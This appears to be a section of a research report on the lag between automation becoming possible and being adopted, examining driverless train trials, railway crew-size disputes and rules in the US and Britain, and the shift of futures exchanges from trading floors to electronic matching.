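The brochure *AutomatedTrain* (Digitale Schiene Deutschland, 2026) describes a similar German project of the same name, which ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million of government money. At a test center in Wegberg-Wildenrath, a Siemens train started itself, ran its own checks, and traveled from its parking place to a platform without a driver, at up to 40 kilometers an hour. It used its own sensors to detect obstacles and could sound the horn or brake. The project also ran Bosch's obstacle detector on a Stuttgart suburban train on the ordinary network, but only in shadow mode, meaning the software monitored the track without controlling the train.

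Siemens drew a much broader conclusion. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, an executive says that the project demonstrates that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible". Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, repeated the claim as proof that such driving is technically possible on regular railway infrastructure. But the driverless runs took place at Siemens' own test center, and at 40 kilometers an hour the train needed roughly 60 meters to stop rather than a kilometer. The runs are good evidence that trains could soon park themselves, but they provide very little evidence about how a driverless express would handle a level crossing in fog.

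Claij also mentions an earlier Dutch trial, in which the manufacturer CAF and Dutch Railways showed in 2023 that a train could travel a few kilometers by itself from a yard to Groningen station. The train carried no passengers.

### Lag or missing capability

Some of the six explanations for delay given at the start of the report may matter later on main lines. Railways could face union opposition, and some countries set a minimum crew by law. In a survey of 519 people in 23 countries, summarized by Europe's Rail, most preferred partial automation to trains with no staff. German researchers found more support for driverless trains in cities than on long journeys, according to DLR's *Autonomous rail transport* (2026).

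Regulators and unions can't yet account for the absence of unattended trains on ordinary main lines, because nobody has shown that such a train could do the whole job. If they were the main obstacle, there should be a system already tested at normal speeds in normal traffic and waiting for permission. Instead, developers have chosen low speeds and short movements for their trials. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, which plans to introduce automation in five stages, acknowledges that extensive development work is still needed. It also lists legal and operational conditions as challenges, so permission may well take time once the technology is ready. For now, the lag between capability and unattended use can't be measured on main lines with mixed traffic, because the capability hasn't been demonstrated there.

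A real lag is most likely to begin on the slow trips between depots and stations. The distances are short, the trains carry no passengers, and a train that stops for a false alarm does little harm. Rail companies also say they are short of drivers, so they have a reason to use the technology. If trains can park themselves reliably and drivers are still moving them ten years later, reluctance or rules will be a much better explanation for that than they are for keeping drivers on the open line today.

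## Crew-size rules and guard disputes on the railways

A freight train in the steam age might have carried five or six people, and railways began cutting that number decades before anyone proposed an empty cab. Every cut left a driver in charge, so these disputes concern attended trains with smaller crews. Machinery had often taken over a crew member's main task long before railways cut the job.

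### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler supplied with fuel and water, but a diesel has no fire to feed. American railroads began buying diesels in the 1930s, and the firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, soon won protection for its members. In the National Diesel Agreement of 1937, the railroads promised to keep a fireman on every diesel in mainline passenger service and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. Only small switching engines weighed less. The railroads owned few diesels then, so the promise cost them little, but by 1960 diesels hauled nearly every American train.

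The fireman on a diesel still had some work. He watched the left side of the track, called out signals, checked the engines on the move, and could stop the train if the engineer (driver) fell ill. He was also learning to be an engineer. The railroads argued that a brakeman already rode in the cab of most freight trains and could keep the same lookout. A dead-man's control, which applies the brakes when the engineer lets go, dealt with sudden illness.

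In November 1959 the railroads gave notice that they wanted to decide whether freight and yard diesels carried firemen. They estimated that outdated work rules of all kinds cost them about $600 million a year, and they campaigned against "featherbedding", or paying people for work nobody needed. President Eisenhower appointed a commission of railroad, union and public members, which concluded in February 1962 that freight and yard diesels could run safely without firemen. The unions rejected its report. A year later the Supreme Court ruled that the railroads had exhausted the bargaining procedures and could impose the change, and the unions prepared to strike. On 28 August 1963, hours before the strike was due to begin, Congress sent the question to compulsory arbitration, something it had never done in peacetime.

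The arbitrators announced their award that November. Railroads could drop the fireman from 90 percent of freight and yard crews, and union officials would choose the 10 percent that kept one. Firemen with less than two years' service could lose their jobs with severance pay. Those with two to ten years kept theirs unless the railroad offered them comparable work, and those with more than ten could stay until they retired or left. Lawsuits held up the cuts until the spring of 1964. Press accounts usually put the number of jobs at stake at about 32,000:

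Posts the railroads could abolish ≈ 90 percent × 32,000 ≈ 28,800

About 18,000 of the jobs had gone by the time the award expired in January 1966, and the protection for longer-serving men probably explains most of the difference. The union struck eight railroads for four days that spring to get the jobs back. The dispute lasted until 1972, when a new agreement let the remaining jobs disappear as their holders left.

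The award came 26 years after the agreement, but steam locomotives outnumbered diesels until about 1952, so for the industry as a whole the contract preserved the post for roughly twelve years after most locomotives had stopped needing it. This is the clearest case of a labor agreement delaying automation in the industries examined so far. The railroads ran much the same diesels in 1965 as in 1962, but the rules for staffing them had changed.

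Some states also had "full crew" laws, which the award did not override. Arkansas required many freight trains to carry a fireman, an engineer, a conductor and three brakemen. The railroads challenged these laws up to the Supreme Court, where both sides offered accident statistics. In 1968 the Court found the evidence conflicting and left the decision to the state legislature.

### From five people to two

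The average train crew fell from around five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the latest ruling on crew size, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Railroads and unions negotiated most of these reductions. In the 1980s, for example, a radio device on the last car replaced the crew in the caboose. The remaining two were an engineer, who controls the train's movement, and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

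Labor agreements have also protected conductors' jobs. In 2014, union members at BNSF, one of the largest American railroads, voted down a deal that would have allowed engineer-only trains on lines with automatic protection against collisions and speeding. No federal rule set crew size at the time.

In July 2013, a crude-oil train that its lone engineer had parked for the night rolled away and derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The accident prompted the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, to ask an advisory committee the next month to study crew size. The committee's working group could not agree on recommendations. In March 2016 the FRA proposed a minimum of two people on most trains, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more dangerous.

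In May 2019, under a new administration, the FRA withdrew the proposal because the statistics were still missing, and said a staffing rule would hinder automation. By then Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains had been running without crews for ten months. The FRA also declared that its withdrawal overrode state laws on crew size, and California, Washington and Nevada sued. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size* reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the withdrawal in February 2021. The FRA had proposed requiring at least two crew members, but in effect it limited crews to one without warning the public that it might. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the large railroads, complained that the judges were holding the industry to "20th century staffing rules".

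The FRA tried again in July 2022 to require two-person crews. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor, but unions are good at organizing comments, so the figure doesn't show much about general opinion. In February 2023, a derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, spilled and burned toxic chemicals and brought railroad safety under closer scrutiny, as Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* notes. That train had three people aboard, so the accident was a weak argument for requiring two. The final rule took effect in June 2024.

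### What the 2024 rule requires

The rule requires two crew members by default, with two exceptions that depend on the railroad's size and cargo. Class I railroads are the largest, Class II are regional, and the 600 or so in Class III are short local lines.

| Railroad | Cargo | How it can use one person |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Any | Apply for special approval |
| Class II or III | Not hazardous | Notify the FRA |
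| Class II or III | Hazardous, already carried by one-person crews for two years | Notify the FRA |
| Class II or III | Hazardous, without that record | Apply for special approval |

A railroad that only has to notify the FRA must still adopt operating rules for accidents and radio communication, and fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer becomes unresponsive. A railroad that needs approval must also submit a risk assessment and show that its plan would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The FRA takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. Railroads that win approval send it safety data every year. The rule exempts trains that an operator drives by remote control and some tourist and passenger trains.

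### The railroads' challenge

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule in court. According to Railway Age's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*, they told the court that the FRA was "locking the American rail industry into the past". The government replied that the railroads wanted to remove the second person whenever they thought it prudent, without having to show that it was safe. By then the government's lawyers were working for the second Trump administration. The first had withdrawn the earlier proposal, but SMART-TD (2025) reported after the hearing that the lawyers had argued for the rule alongside the union. SMART-TD represents train crews and descends from a merger that included the old firemen's union.

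On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The railroads mainly argued that Congress had allowed the FRA to make safety rules only "as necessary", and that a rule without data behind it could not be necessary. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, read the phrase as giving the agency discretion. She reasoned that without it, the law would require the agency to regulate every area of railroad safety, whether or not a rule was needed. The railroads also cited a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the government had not first found a significant risk. Rosenbaum replied that the benzene law covered nearly every American workplace and required regulators to address the worst hazards first, while the railroad law covers one industry and puts safety above everything else.

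Rosenbaum also held that the FRA did not need statistics. It had research on how crews share the mental work of running a train, evidence that freight trains were getting longer, and testimony from railroad workers. Automatic protection systems were new and sometimes failed, and the FRA had listed eight safety functions that conductors performed and the systems did not. Major accidents are rare, Rosenbaum wrote, so a regulator that wanted statistical certainty would have to wait for a substantial number of them to happen.

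The railroads' other objections also failed. They said the FRA had not justified reversing its 2019 position, and the majority replied that the Ninth Circuit had vacated that position. They argued correctly that the agency had missed a twelve-month rulemaking deadline, taking about 21 months, but the law set no penalty for missing it. The majority also saw no conflict with a 2008 law that requires railroads to run their own risk-reduction programs. The short lines objected to fitting alerters on trains that never exceed 25 miles an hour. Rosenbaum answered that a slow train will still keep going if its only crew member collapses.

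Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. She noted that the FRA had admitted changing its position, and that the Ninth Circuit had faulted the agency for overriding state laws, not for finding the evidence too thin to justify a two-person rule. In her view, the FRA had used largely the same research to reach the opposite conclusion without explaining why. Its evidence on longer trains came from a study published the same month as the 2019 withdrawal, and one of its sources on the risks of new technology dated from 2009.

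Branch's objection about money seems the stronger of the two. The FRA put the cost of the rule at $6.6 million over ten years, counting alerters, paperwork and its own administration. It included no pay for second crew members, on the grounds that large railroads already had them and could apply to do without. Suppose, for illustration, that a conductor costs $100,000 a year, and ignore interest:

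$6,600,000 ÷ 10 years = $660,000 a year

$660,000 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 6.6 conductors

The railroads objected mainly to losing future savings, since they would hardly have fought for years over the cost of seven conductors. The FRA counted those savings as still available because a railroad might win approval. Rosenbaum accepted this reasoning and added that the agency's 2016 estimate of the net cost of second crew members was only about $2 million over ten years, though that estimate was for a different rule. Branch pointed out that the FRA said at the hearing that it expected two people to remain the general rule.

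Curley (2026), in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*, reported on 25 September that industry groups had asked all the court's judges to rehear the case over the FRA's train-crew rule. In Congress, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri introduced a bill in September 2025 to repeal the rule and let freight railroads decide crew size, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025). A similar bill of his had failed the year before. At least one small railroad, First Coast Railroad, has petitioned for approval to run one-person crews. PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) describes the FRA's April notice asking for public comments on the petition by 14 May.

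### Driver-only trains in Britain

In Britain the argument has mostly been about guards on passenger trains. The guard traditionally closed the doors, checked that nobody was caught in them and signaled to the driver to leave, a sequence called dispatch. Under driver-only operation, the driver handles dispatch from the cab, using mirrors or camera screens.

British Rail, then the state railway, chose the newly electrified line from Bedford to London for its first big driver-only passenger scheme. The new trains arrived in the early 1980s but stood in sidings for about a year while the unions resisted working them without guards. Passenger services began in 1983, after arbitration. Driver-only operation then spread through suburban London and around Glasgow. More than thirty years later it covered only about a third of the country's passenger services by the industry's figures, although the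 authorities had long accepted it as safe. Train companies could have extended it to many more lines, so their reluctance to confront the unions probably explains much of the slow spread. Older trains and platforms without suitable cameras explain some of it.

### The Southern dispute

Southern runs commuter trains between London and the south coast. In 2016 its owner, Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), decided to give drivers control of the doors on routes that still had conductors, as Southern called its guards. The conductors would become "on-board supervisors", who would help passengers and check tickets. GTR promised no compulsory redundancies. The important change was that a train could leave without a supervisor if none was available, whereas a train without a conductor had to be canceled.

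The RMT, the conductors' union, began striking in April 2016. It argued that a guard on the platform could see the whole length of the train as it departed and was there to protect passengers in an emergency. ASLEF, the drivers' union, complained that on a twelve-car train a driver had only seconds to check as many as 24 small camera images, perhaps in poor light, while also watching the signals. Drivers also feared prosecution if they missed somebody. ASLEF's first strikes, in December, shut down all of Southern's services, more than 2,000 trains a day.

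The Office of Rail and Road, the safety regulator, published its inspection of Southern's plans in January 2017. Its chief inspector, Ian Prosser, concluded that drivers could dispatch the trains safely, provided they had suitable equipment, the right procedures and competent staff. He asked for improvements to some camera images and the lighting at some stations. The unions did not accept that his report had cleared the plans. His conditions matched some of ASLEF's complaints, and GTR could meet those conditions by spending money on cameras and lamps.

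Drivers twice rejected deals that ASLEF's leaders had negotiated, with 54 percent voting against in February 2017 and 52 percent in April. In November, 79 percent accepted a third deal. It gave them a pay rise of 28.5 percent over five years, and GTR agreed to have a second, safety-trained person on the trains covered by the deal except in exceptional circumstances. Drivers continued to operate the doors. The RMT was not part of the deal and kept striking into 2018, but it did not regain control of the doors for guards.

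GTR therefore got less than driver-only operation from a very costly dispute. It could now run a train when the second person failed to turn up, which matters on a crowded railway, but it still had to employ those people. Researchers at the University of Westminster estimated that the dispute had cost the economy about £300 million by the end of 2016. Political motives made both sides less willing to compromise. Early in 2016, a senior official at the transport department had told a public meeting that the government would have to break the drivers' resistance. ScotRail, which faced the same demand from the RMT that year, settled within months by letting drivers open the doors while conductors kept closing them.

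### Does a second person make trains safer?

The strongest argument for a second crew member is the help they can give after something has gone wrong. Freight trains on big American railroads can be nearly three miles long. A conductor walking at three miles an hour needs about an hour to reach the far end, and a lone engineer would have to leave the cab empty to do so. Workers told the FRA about conductors who uncoupled cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing, and about one who climbed onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a small child off the track when the horn and bell had failed. After two trains collided at Casselton, North Dakota, in December 2013, crew members helped keep an oil fire from getting much worse.

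These stories show that a second person can help, but not how often, or whether somebody in a truck could have given the same help. The FRA itself said in 2019 that one person following a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the response at Casselton. Many European freight trains run with only a driver, though they are much shorter than American ones.

The evidence from accidents is poor. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The FRA reported that the share of train accidents caused solely by human factors rose from 38.5 percent in 2013 to 45.6 percent in 2022, but the large railroads kept at least two people on main-line trains throughout, so one-person crews can hardly explain the increase. Two people in a cab can also distract each other. A study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman found no firm evidence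 that two-person crews were safer, but the AAR paid for it, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline gets the court's decision backward. The National Taxpayers Union, which filed a brief for the railroads, objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that no substantial data support the rule. Neither the study's finding nor this objection shows that one-person crews are equally safe, because a moderate difference could not have shown up in the data.

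Suppose one-person trains run five million miles a year, two-person trains have one accident per million miles, and the true rate for one-person trains is 20 percent higher:

Expected accidents a year at the two-person rate = 5

Extra accidents a year = 20 percent × 5 = 1

Chance alone would make the yearly count vary by about two either way, so the extra accident would disappear in the noise. For the excess to reach twice the random variation, the expected number of accidents has to be about 100:

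Excess = 20 percent × 100 = 20

Random variation = √100 = 10

At five a year, that takes twenty years.

Britain has much more experience of both methods, on busy lines and over decades. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, found no sign in the accident record that driver-only dispatch was more dangerous for passengers. The unions instead cited earlier research for the same body, which had suggested that the practice might make some accidents more likely or their consequences worse. Both findings can be true if drivers and equipment have compensated for the added risk. The accident records are also hard to compare, because driver-only lines tend to have newer trains and better cameras.

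Individual accidents support both sides. In 2011 a guard at James Street station in Liverpool looked along a train and signaled it to leave while a sixteen-year-old girl was leaning against it. She fell between the train and the platform and died, and a court jailed the guard for manslaughter. In 2015 a driver-only train at Hayes and Harlington, in west London, dragged a passenger along the platform by her trapped hand after the driver failed to see her. A guard looking along the train might have seen her.

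With evidence this weak, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA would not require a second crew member without proof of a benefit, but since 2024 it has required large railroads to prove that removing one does no harm. None of these railroads has a record of running its main lines with one person, so they can only argue from a risk assessment, much as the makers of automatic landing systems did. Railroads that win approval must file annual reports, which could eventually provide better data, but only if the FRA approves enough applications.

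## Trading floors after electronic trading became possible

Computers could match buyers with sellers by the late 1970s, but the largest futures exchanges, in Chicago and London, kept their trading floors until the late 1990s or later. The people whose work was at risk often owned the exchange and could vote on whether to automate it, whereas on the railways, unions and regulators often set the minimum train crew.

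A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a future date. The trading floor brought buyers and sellers together to agree on that price, and computers took over this job. People still decided what to trade. Unattended operation here means that no person matches the orders.

### How a pit and an order book match a trade

Under open outcry, traders stood face to face in a stepped ring called a pit. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi, 1998), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, describes how an order was handled. A customer telephoned a broker, who time-stamped the order and sent it to a booth on the exchange floor. A clerk there wrote a second ticket and carried it to the firm's trader, or passed on the order by hand signal. The trader shouted and signaled the order until somebody accepted it, and both traders wrote down the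 deal. At the end of the day the clearinghouse, which settles the trades, compared the two records. A mismatch, called an "out trade", could cost somebody a lot of money. Many people in the pit were "locals", who traded only for themselves and were often willing to take the other side of a customer's order.

An electronic exchange replaces all of this with a list. Traders enter orders at terminals, and a central computer ranks them by price and then, usually, by time of arrival. It makes a trade as soon as somebody offers to pay at least the lowest selling price. Suppose one seller offers 10 contracts at 100.02, a second offers 5 at the same price a few seconds later, and a third offers 20 at 100.03. If a buyer then orders 12 at 100.02, the computer takes 10 from the first seller and 2 from the second, whose other 3 stay on the list. Since there is only one record, an out trade cannot happen,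 although people can still enter an order incorrectly.

Electronic trading was cheaper as well. DTB, the screen-based exchange in Frankfurt, calculated that labor costs for the same contract were two to three times higher on the London floor. DTB had an interest in that result, but *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) reached a similar estimate for labor and equipment together.

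### What floor traders said a screen could not do

Floor traders mostly defended the pit by arguing that it was more liquid, meaning that people could trade quickly without moving the price. A crowd of locals looking for small profits gave customers somebody to trade with at almost any moment. Traders in the pit could also see who was buying and how urgently, which helped them avoid dealing with somebody who knew more than they did, while on most screens the other side was anonymous.

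Another argument for floor trading was speed. Tsang's 1999 Bank of Canada article, *Open outcry and electronic trading in futures exchanges*, explains that a pit trader could withdraw an offer by lowering a hand, while a screen trader had to cancel it and risked a sudden price change in the meantime. Floor traders also handled large and complicated orders, such as buying one contract while selling another, better than early screen systems did.

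Some of these claims were true at the time but described faults that engineers could fix. In July 1998 a trader on MATIF, the Paris futures exchange, accidentally pressed a quick-trade button repeatedly and sold more than 10,000 bond contracts. Tsang suggests that a human broker might have queried the order. MATIF responded by requiring two keystrokes for a trade and halting large orders at prices far from the market.

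The pit also had faults that its defenders mentioned less often. Prices could differ from one side of a crowded pit to the other, and a good offer could go unanswered because nobody noticed the trader making it. Dishonest brokers could trade ahead of their customers, and paper tickets made this hard to prove.

### The first automated exchanges

Focus' *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (2011), an article by a former exchange official, describes the earliest systems. In 1977 the New York Stock Exchange began listing bond orders on a computer that suggested matches, but brokers had to approve each one. Toronto's stock exchange started matching orders electronically the same year, though only for stocks that few people traded. Cincinnati's exchange became the first to automate completely in 1980, when it was losing business and its board felt it had nothing to lose. When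 its share of trading approached 5 percent, it met fierce resistance from New York, and no other stock exchange followed for almost a decade.

The first electronic futures exchange, INTEX, opened in Bermuda in October 1984. Its founders had wanted to open in the United States but expected the established exchanges to hold up approval. Only 142 gold contracts changed hands on the first day, and business never improved. INTEX had chosen a product whose price had been falling for years, but the Chicago exchanges also hinted to brokerage firms that they might lose their best booths on the floor if they sent INTEX any orders.

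New Zealand's futures exchange, which opened in January 1985, used screens because its founders, wool traders in four towns, could not agree on where to put a trading floor. Sweden's OM followed that June, made a profit in its first year, and was handling 30,000 options contracts a day within two years.

These exchanges show that electronic trading could handle modest markets from about 1985, but not when it could handle the busiest ones, where thousands of traders might react to the same news within seconds. LIFFE, the London International Financial Futures Exchange, had its own after-hours screens from 1989, but the system was too weak to replace the floor. The best evidence for the busiest markets comes from the one major contract that traded for years on both a floor exchange and a screen exchange.

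### The contest for the Bund

LIFFE opened in 1982 and copied its methods from Chicago. In September 1988 it began trading futures on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond, because German law treated futures as gambling. The contract soon became LIFFE's largest. After the law changed, seventeen German banks set up the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which opened in January 1990 with screens and no floor. It launched a nearly identical Bund contract that November.

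*How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) describes a disappointing start for DTB. Few firms outside Germany took part, and even German banks had good reason to prefer London, where there were more people to trade with. In mid-1991 the leading banks agreed among themselves to keep offering prices on DTB, and its share rose to almost 20 percent by July. The banks later committed to specific volumes.

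DTB then held about 30 percent of the market for years before taking the rest in a few months. *The end of Liffe as we know it* (Hulse, 1998) and *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity, 1998) reported the monthly figures as London lost its lead.

| Period | LIFFE (floor) | DTB (screens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 81% | 19% | Sarkar and Tozzi |
| 1992 to 1996 | about 70% | about 30% | Cantillon and Yin |
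| 1997 | about 58% | about 42% | Sarkar and Tozzi |
| January 1998 | 43.5% | 56.5% | Hulse |
| February 1998 | 39% | 61% | Hulse |
| March 1998 | about 30% | about 70% | Verity |
| April 1998 | 19% | 81% | Verity |
| July 1998 | under 5% | over 95% | Pirrong |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | Pirrong |

The sources disagree about LIFFE's market share in 1997. Verity and Hulse both put it at around 70 percent that summer, which looks a little high, because Pirrong puts it at about 65 percent in January and falling all year. Cantillon and Yin show LIFFE and DTB almost level by December, while Pirrong still puts DTB at 40 percent. On either estimate, LIFFE's share fell by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points in the first four months of 1998.

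### Why the market moved all at once

Economists call this pattern tipping. Traders prefer to trade where others already do, because a large order moves the price less in a busy market. A new exchange can therefore be cheaper to run but cost more to use. Suppose a trade costs $5 in fees and labor on the floor and $1 on a screen. Each trade also moves the price, which costs the trader $10 multiplied by the share of trading on the other exchange.

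Floor has 75 percent: floor = 5 + 2.50 = $7.50, screen = 1 + 7.50 = $8.50

Floor has 65 percent: floor = 5 + 3.50 = $8.50, screen = 1 + 6.50 = $7.50

Floor has 30 percent: floor = 5 + 7 = $12, screen = 1 + 3 = $4

In this example the floor is cheaper as long as it keeps more than 70 percent of the trading. Below that share, every trader who leaves raises the cost for those who stay. With these numbers the screen exchange would also lose all its business if it began with less than 30 percent. DTB might well have lost its business this way if the German banks had not promised to keep trading there.

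The actual cost differences were much smaller. Pirrong estimates that a gap of about 3 percent of total trading costs was enough to move Bund trading to DTB. LIFFE lost about 1.1 percentage points of market share a month in 1997, and about 8 a month between January and July 1998. DTB had cut its fees that January, so that larger traders paid nothing for each additional contract. LIFFE did not cut its own until 27 March. Pirrong concludes that DTB's lower fees and running costs caused the shift, but only because the banks had already built up enough trading on DTB to make the fees matter.

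Cantillon and Yin studied who joined each exchange by following 578 financial groups from 1990 to 1999. They compared four explanations: that DTB attracted traders who cared less about liquidity, that it offered a better range of products, that it became easier to reach from abroad, and that German banks came under political pressure to use it. Easier access from abroad explained the most. LIFFE's members had to have staff in London. DTB's members at first had to have an office in Germany, but only because regulators required it. French and Dutch firms gained access in September 1994. In January 1996 a European directive opened the exchange to firms throughout the European Union, and that February American regulators agreed to allow DTB's screens in the United States. By November 1997, 65 of DTB's 171 members were trading from outside Germany.

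Of the 361 groups that belonged to neither exchange and then joined one, 285 chose DTB. Even without the 50 or so that joined when DTB opened, before it had a Bund contract, these newcomers far outnumbered the LIFFE members who moved or added a second membership, who numbered at most 75. But the results were preliminary, and the data cover only who joined, not how much they traded. A few large London firms could have moved more business than dozens of small newcomers. Both accounts may be right, since Pirrong was mainly explaining why the market tipped when it did, while Cantillon and Yin were mainly explaining how DTB had grown large enough for that to happen.

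### How good the screens were

Studies in the mid-1990s disagreed about whether Bund futures were cheaper to trade on LIFFE's floor or on DTB's electronic market. *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998), a Bank of England paper, attributed much of the disagreement to the kind of price data each study used. It found that the two markets had similar trading costs and contributed about equally to setting the price. The floor kept two advantages. Its trades were larger, and business tended to move there when prices were volatile, much as its defenders had claimed. The comparison covers a period around 1995, when LIFFE still had more than twice as much Bund business as DTB.

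Taking 1995 as the capability date for the busiest contracts, the two counts for the Bund are:

Loose count = 1998 − 1977 = 21 years

Strict count = 1998 − 1995 = 3 years

The strict count could reasonably be shorter. Pirrong measured how far a trade moved the price and found that the floor was clearly better than DTB in mid-1997, but that the two were roughly level by November. DTB was weaker on this measure partly because fewer people used it, which was not a fault in its software. Unlike an elevator or a train, a trading system improves as more people use it, so the date it became capable depends partly on how soon traders start using it.

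Informed observers also misjudged how soon screens would replace floor trading. In January 1998, the month DTB overtook LIFFE, Sarkar and Tozzi wrote that open outcry was still the best way to trade highly active contracts and that screens were unlikely to replace floor traders on large and complex trades soon.

### The members' vote

LIFFE's members owned the exchange, and a share carried the right to trade on its floor. Daniel Hodson, then its chief executive, described the result in his lecture *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (Hodson, 1999). In July 1997 the board spent two days at a country hotel deciding whether to put most of the exchange's resources into electronic trading. The elected members split 10 to 10. Hodson and two outside directors all voted for electronic trading, making it 13 to 10.

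The decision had little effect. Hodson says there was no consensus for it on the board or among the members, and that the board later came close to rejecting electronic trading outright. In the same month as the decision, LIFFE announced at its annual meeting that open outcry was "the fairest and most efficient" system and would remain its main method of trading for the foreseeable future. It had earlier turned down an alliance with the Chicago Board of Trade that might have helped keep Bund trading in London.

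By June 1998 LIFFE had lost almost all its trading in Bund futures. *Liffe sees its future in electronic trading* (Verity, 1998) reported that members voted 97.5 percent in favour of a new electronic system to run alongside the floor. They also agreed to let outsiders buy shares and to run the exchange for profit. The floor had become much less valuable to its owners. The Independent reported that LIFFE shares with trading rights had fallen from more than £100,000 to £50,000 or less within a few months. Screens had improved somewhat over the previous eleven months, but not nearly enough to explain the members' change of mind, and Hodson called DTB's system old and "creaking".

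Self-interest was probably not the only reason for the resistance. Hodson says members sincerely believed that the floor's liquidity would always win, and until 1997 they had good evidence for it. Some changed their minds before the vote. David Kyte, an independent trader who had been an outspoken defender of open outcry, resigned from the board in March 1998 because it was moving too slowly. Hodson was explaining his own failure, so he had a reason to blame the way members governed the exchange. Even a firmer vote in 1997 might have come too late. Hodson thinks a bond trading system could have been ready for testing by the second quarter of 1998, when DTB already had about four-fifths of the market.

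The wider record supports the view that member ownership slowed automation. Eight of the first ten derivatives exchanges to go fully electronic were new and had no floor traders to protect. DTB's members held no shares or votes in the exchange. LIFFE moved the Bund to its old electronic system on 3 August 1998, stopped being a members' cooperative in February 1999, and had closed its last pits by the end of 2000.

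### Paris and Chicago

MATIF also had an established floor, but it closed much faster. In April 1998 the exchange began running screens alongside the pits. In Euromoney's *Exchanges*, Brian Kaye, chairman of the brokerage firm Fimat, said brokers "had no choice" but to close their floor teams within two days. InvestmentNews' *Pits Are Now the Pits* says the trial lasted two months, and Euronext, which later took over MATIF, dates the move to electronic trading to 26 June. The pits lasted less than three months after the screens arrived, and most of the trading probably left in the first week.

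Tsang reports that the new system failed so often before the market opened that MATIF had to start trading late on several days. Brokers left the floor anyway, presumably because they could not afford two sets of staff for the same orders. Mondo Visione reports that MATIF lost 344 million francs in 1998, partly because of the cost of closing the floor and partly because of falling volumes and prices.

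Chicago avoided that kind of direct competition for much longer. In 1987 the leaders of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) asked its members to approve Globex, an electronic system for trading at night. They feared that Japanese exchanges would copy the CME's contracts if Asian customers had to stay up all night to trade them. To win the vote, they promised that Globex would never open during regular trading hours unless the members agreed, and that members would receive 70 percent of its profits. Globex opened in June 1992. The Chicago Board of Trade developed a trading screen that imitated a pit. Floor traders loved it, but few others did, and it never went on sale.

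American exchanges continued to invest in trading floors. By January 1998 the Board of Trade had spent $180 million on new pits, and the New York Mercantile Exchange had spent $228 million. But in 1997 the CME had made a small exception to floor trading by introducing the E-mini, a smaller version of its S&P 500 stock index contract that traded on Globex around the clock. Members had less reason to resist it because the full-sized contract stayed in the pit.

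The CME stopped being a members' association in 2000, and by 2004 more than half of its trading was electronic. The New York Mercantile Exchange relied on its floor for longer. In February 2006 ICE, a rival electronic exchange, listed a copy of New York's main crude oil contract and took about 30 percent of the market within months. New York then listed its own contracts on Globex, the CME's electronic system, soon enough to avoid losing the market as LIFFE had. It could do this partly because the CME already had a working system.

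In July 2015 the CME's parent company closed most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York, when they handled only about 1 percent of its futures trading. The date of the closures exaggerates the delay:

Loose count = 2015 − 1992 = 23 years

Strict count = 2004 − 1995 = 9 years

The nine years are a real lag, since screens had already handled a very busy contract, the Bund. The lag was three times as long as in London, where members faced a rival that customers could easily switch to. For most of those nine years, no electronic exchange seriously threatened the CME's main contracts. The last eleven years, from 2004 to 2015, were mostly spent slowly closing the floor, because computers already handled most of the trading.

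### The floors that remain

A few floors are still open in 2026, and most of them trade something more complicated than a single futures contract. The largest is probably the Cboe's pit in Chicago for options on the S&P 500 index. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. Each combination of price and expiry date is a separate contract, and customers often want several at once. Suppose there are 20 expiry dates and 100 prices, with an option to buy and an option to sell at each:

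Separate contracts = 20 × 100 × 2 = 4,000

Possible pairs = 4,000 × 3,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 8 million

No order book could have buyers and sellers waiting for every pair of options contracts. Computers can price a combination from the prices of the separate contracts, and they now handle most options trades. But a broker with a very large order can still get a good price by asking a group of traders. The CME kept a pit for options on short-term interest rates for much the same reason when it permanently closed most of its other pits in 2021.

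The floor traders of 1998 were therefore partly right about complex trades, but they underestimated what electronic systems could handle. In May 1998 LIFFE's spokesman told Verity that no electronic system could replicate the pit for its short-term interest rate contracts. LIFFE moved those contracts to screens the following year.

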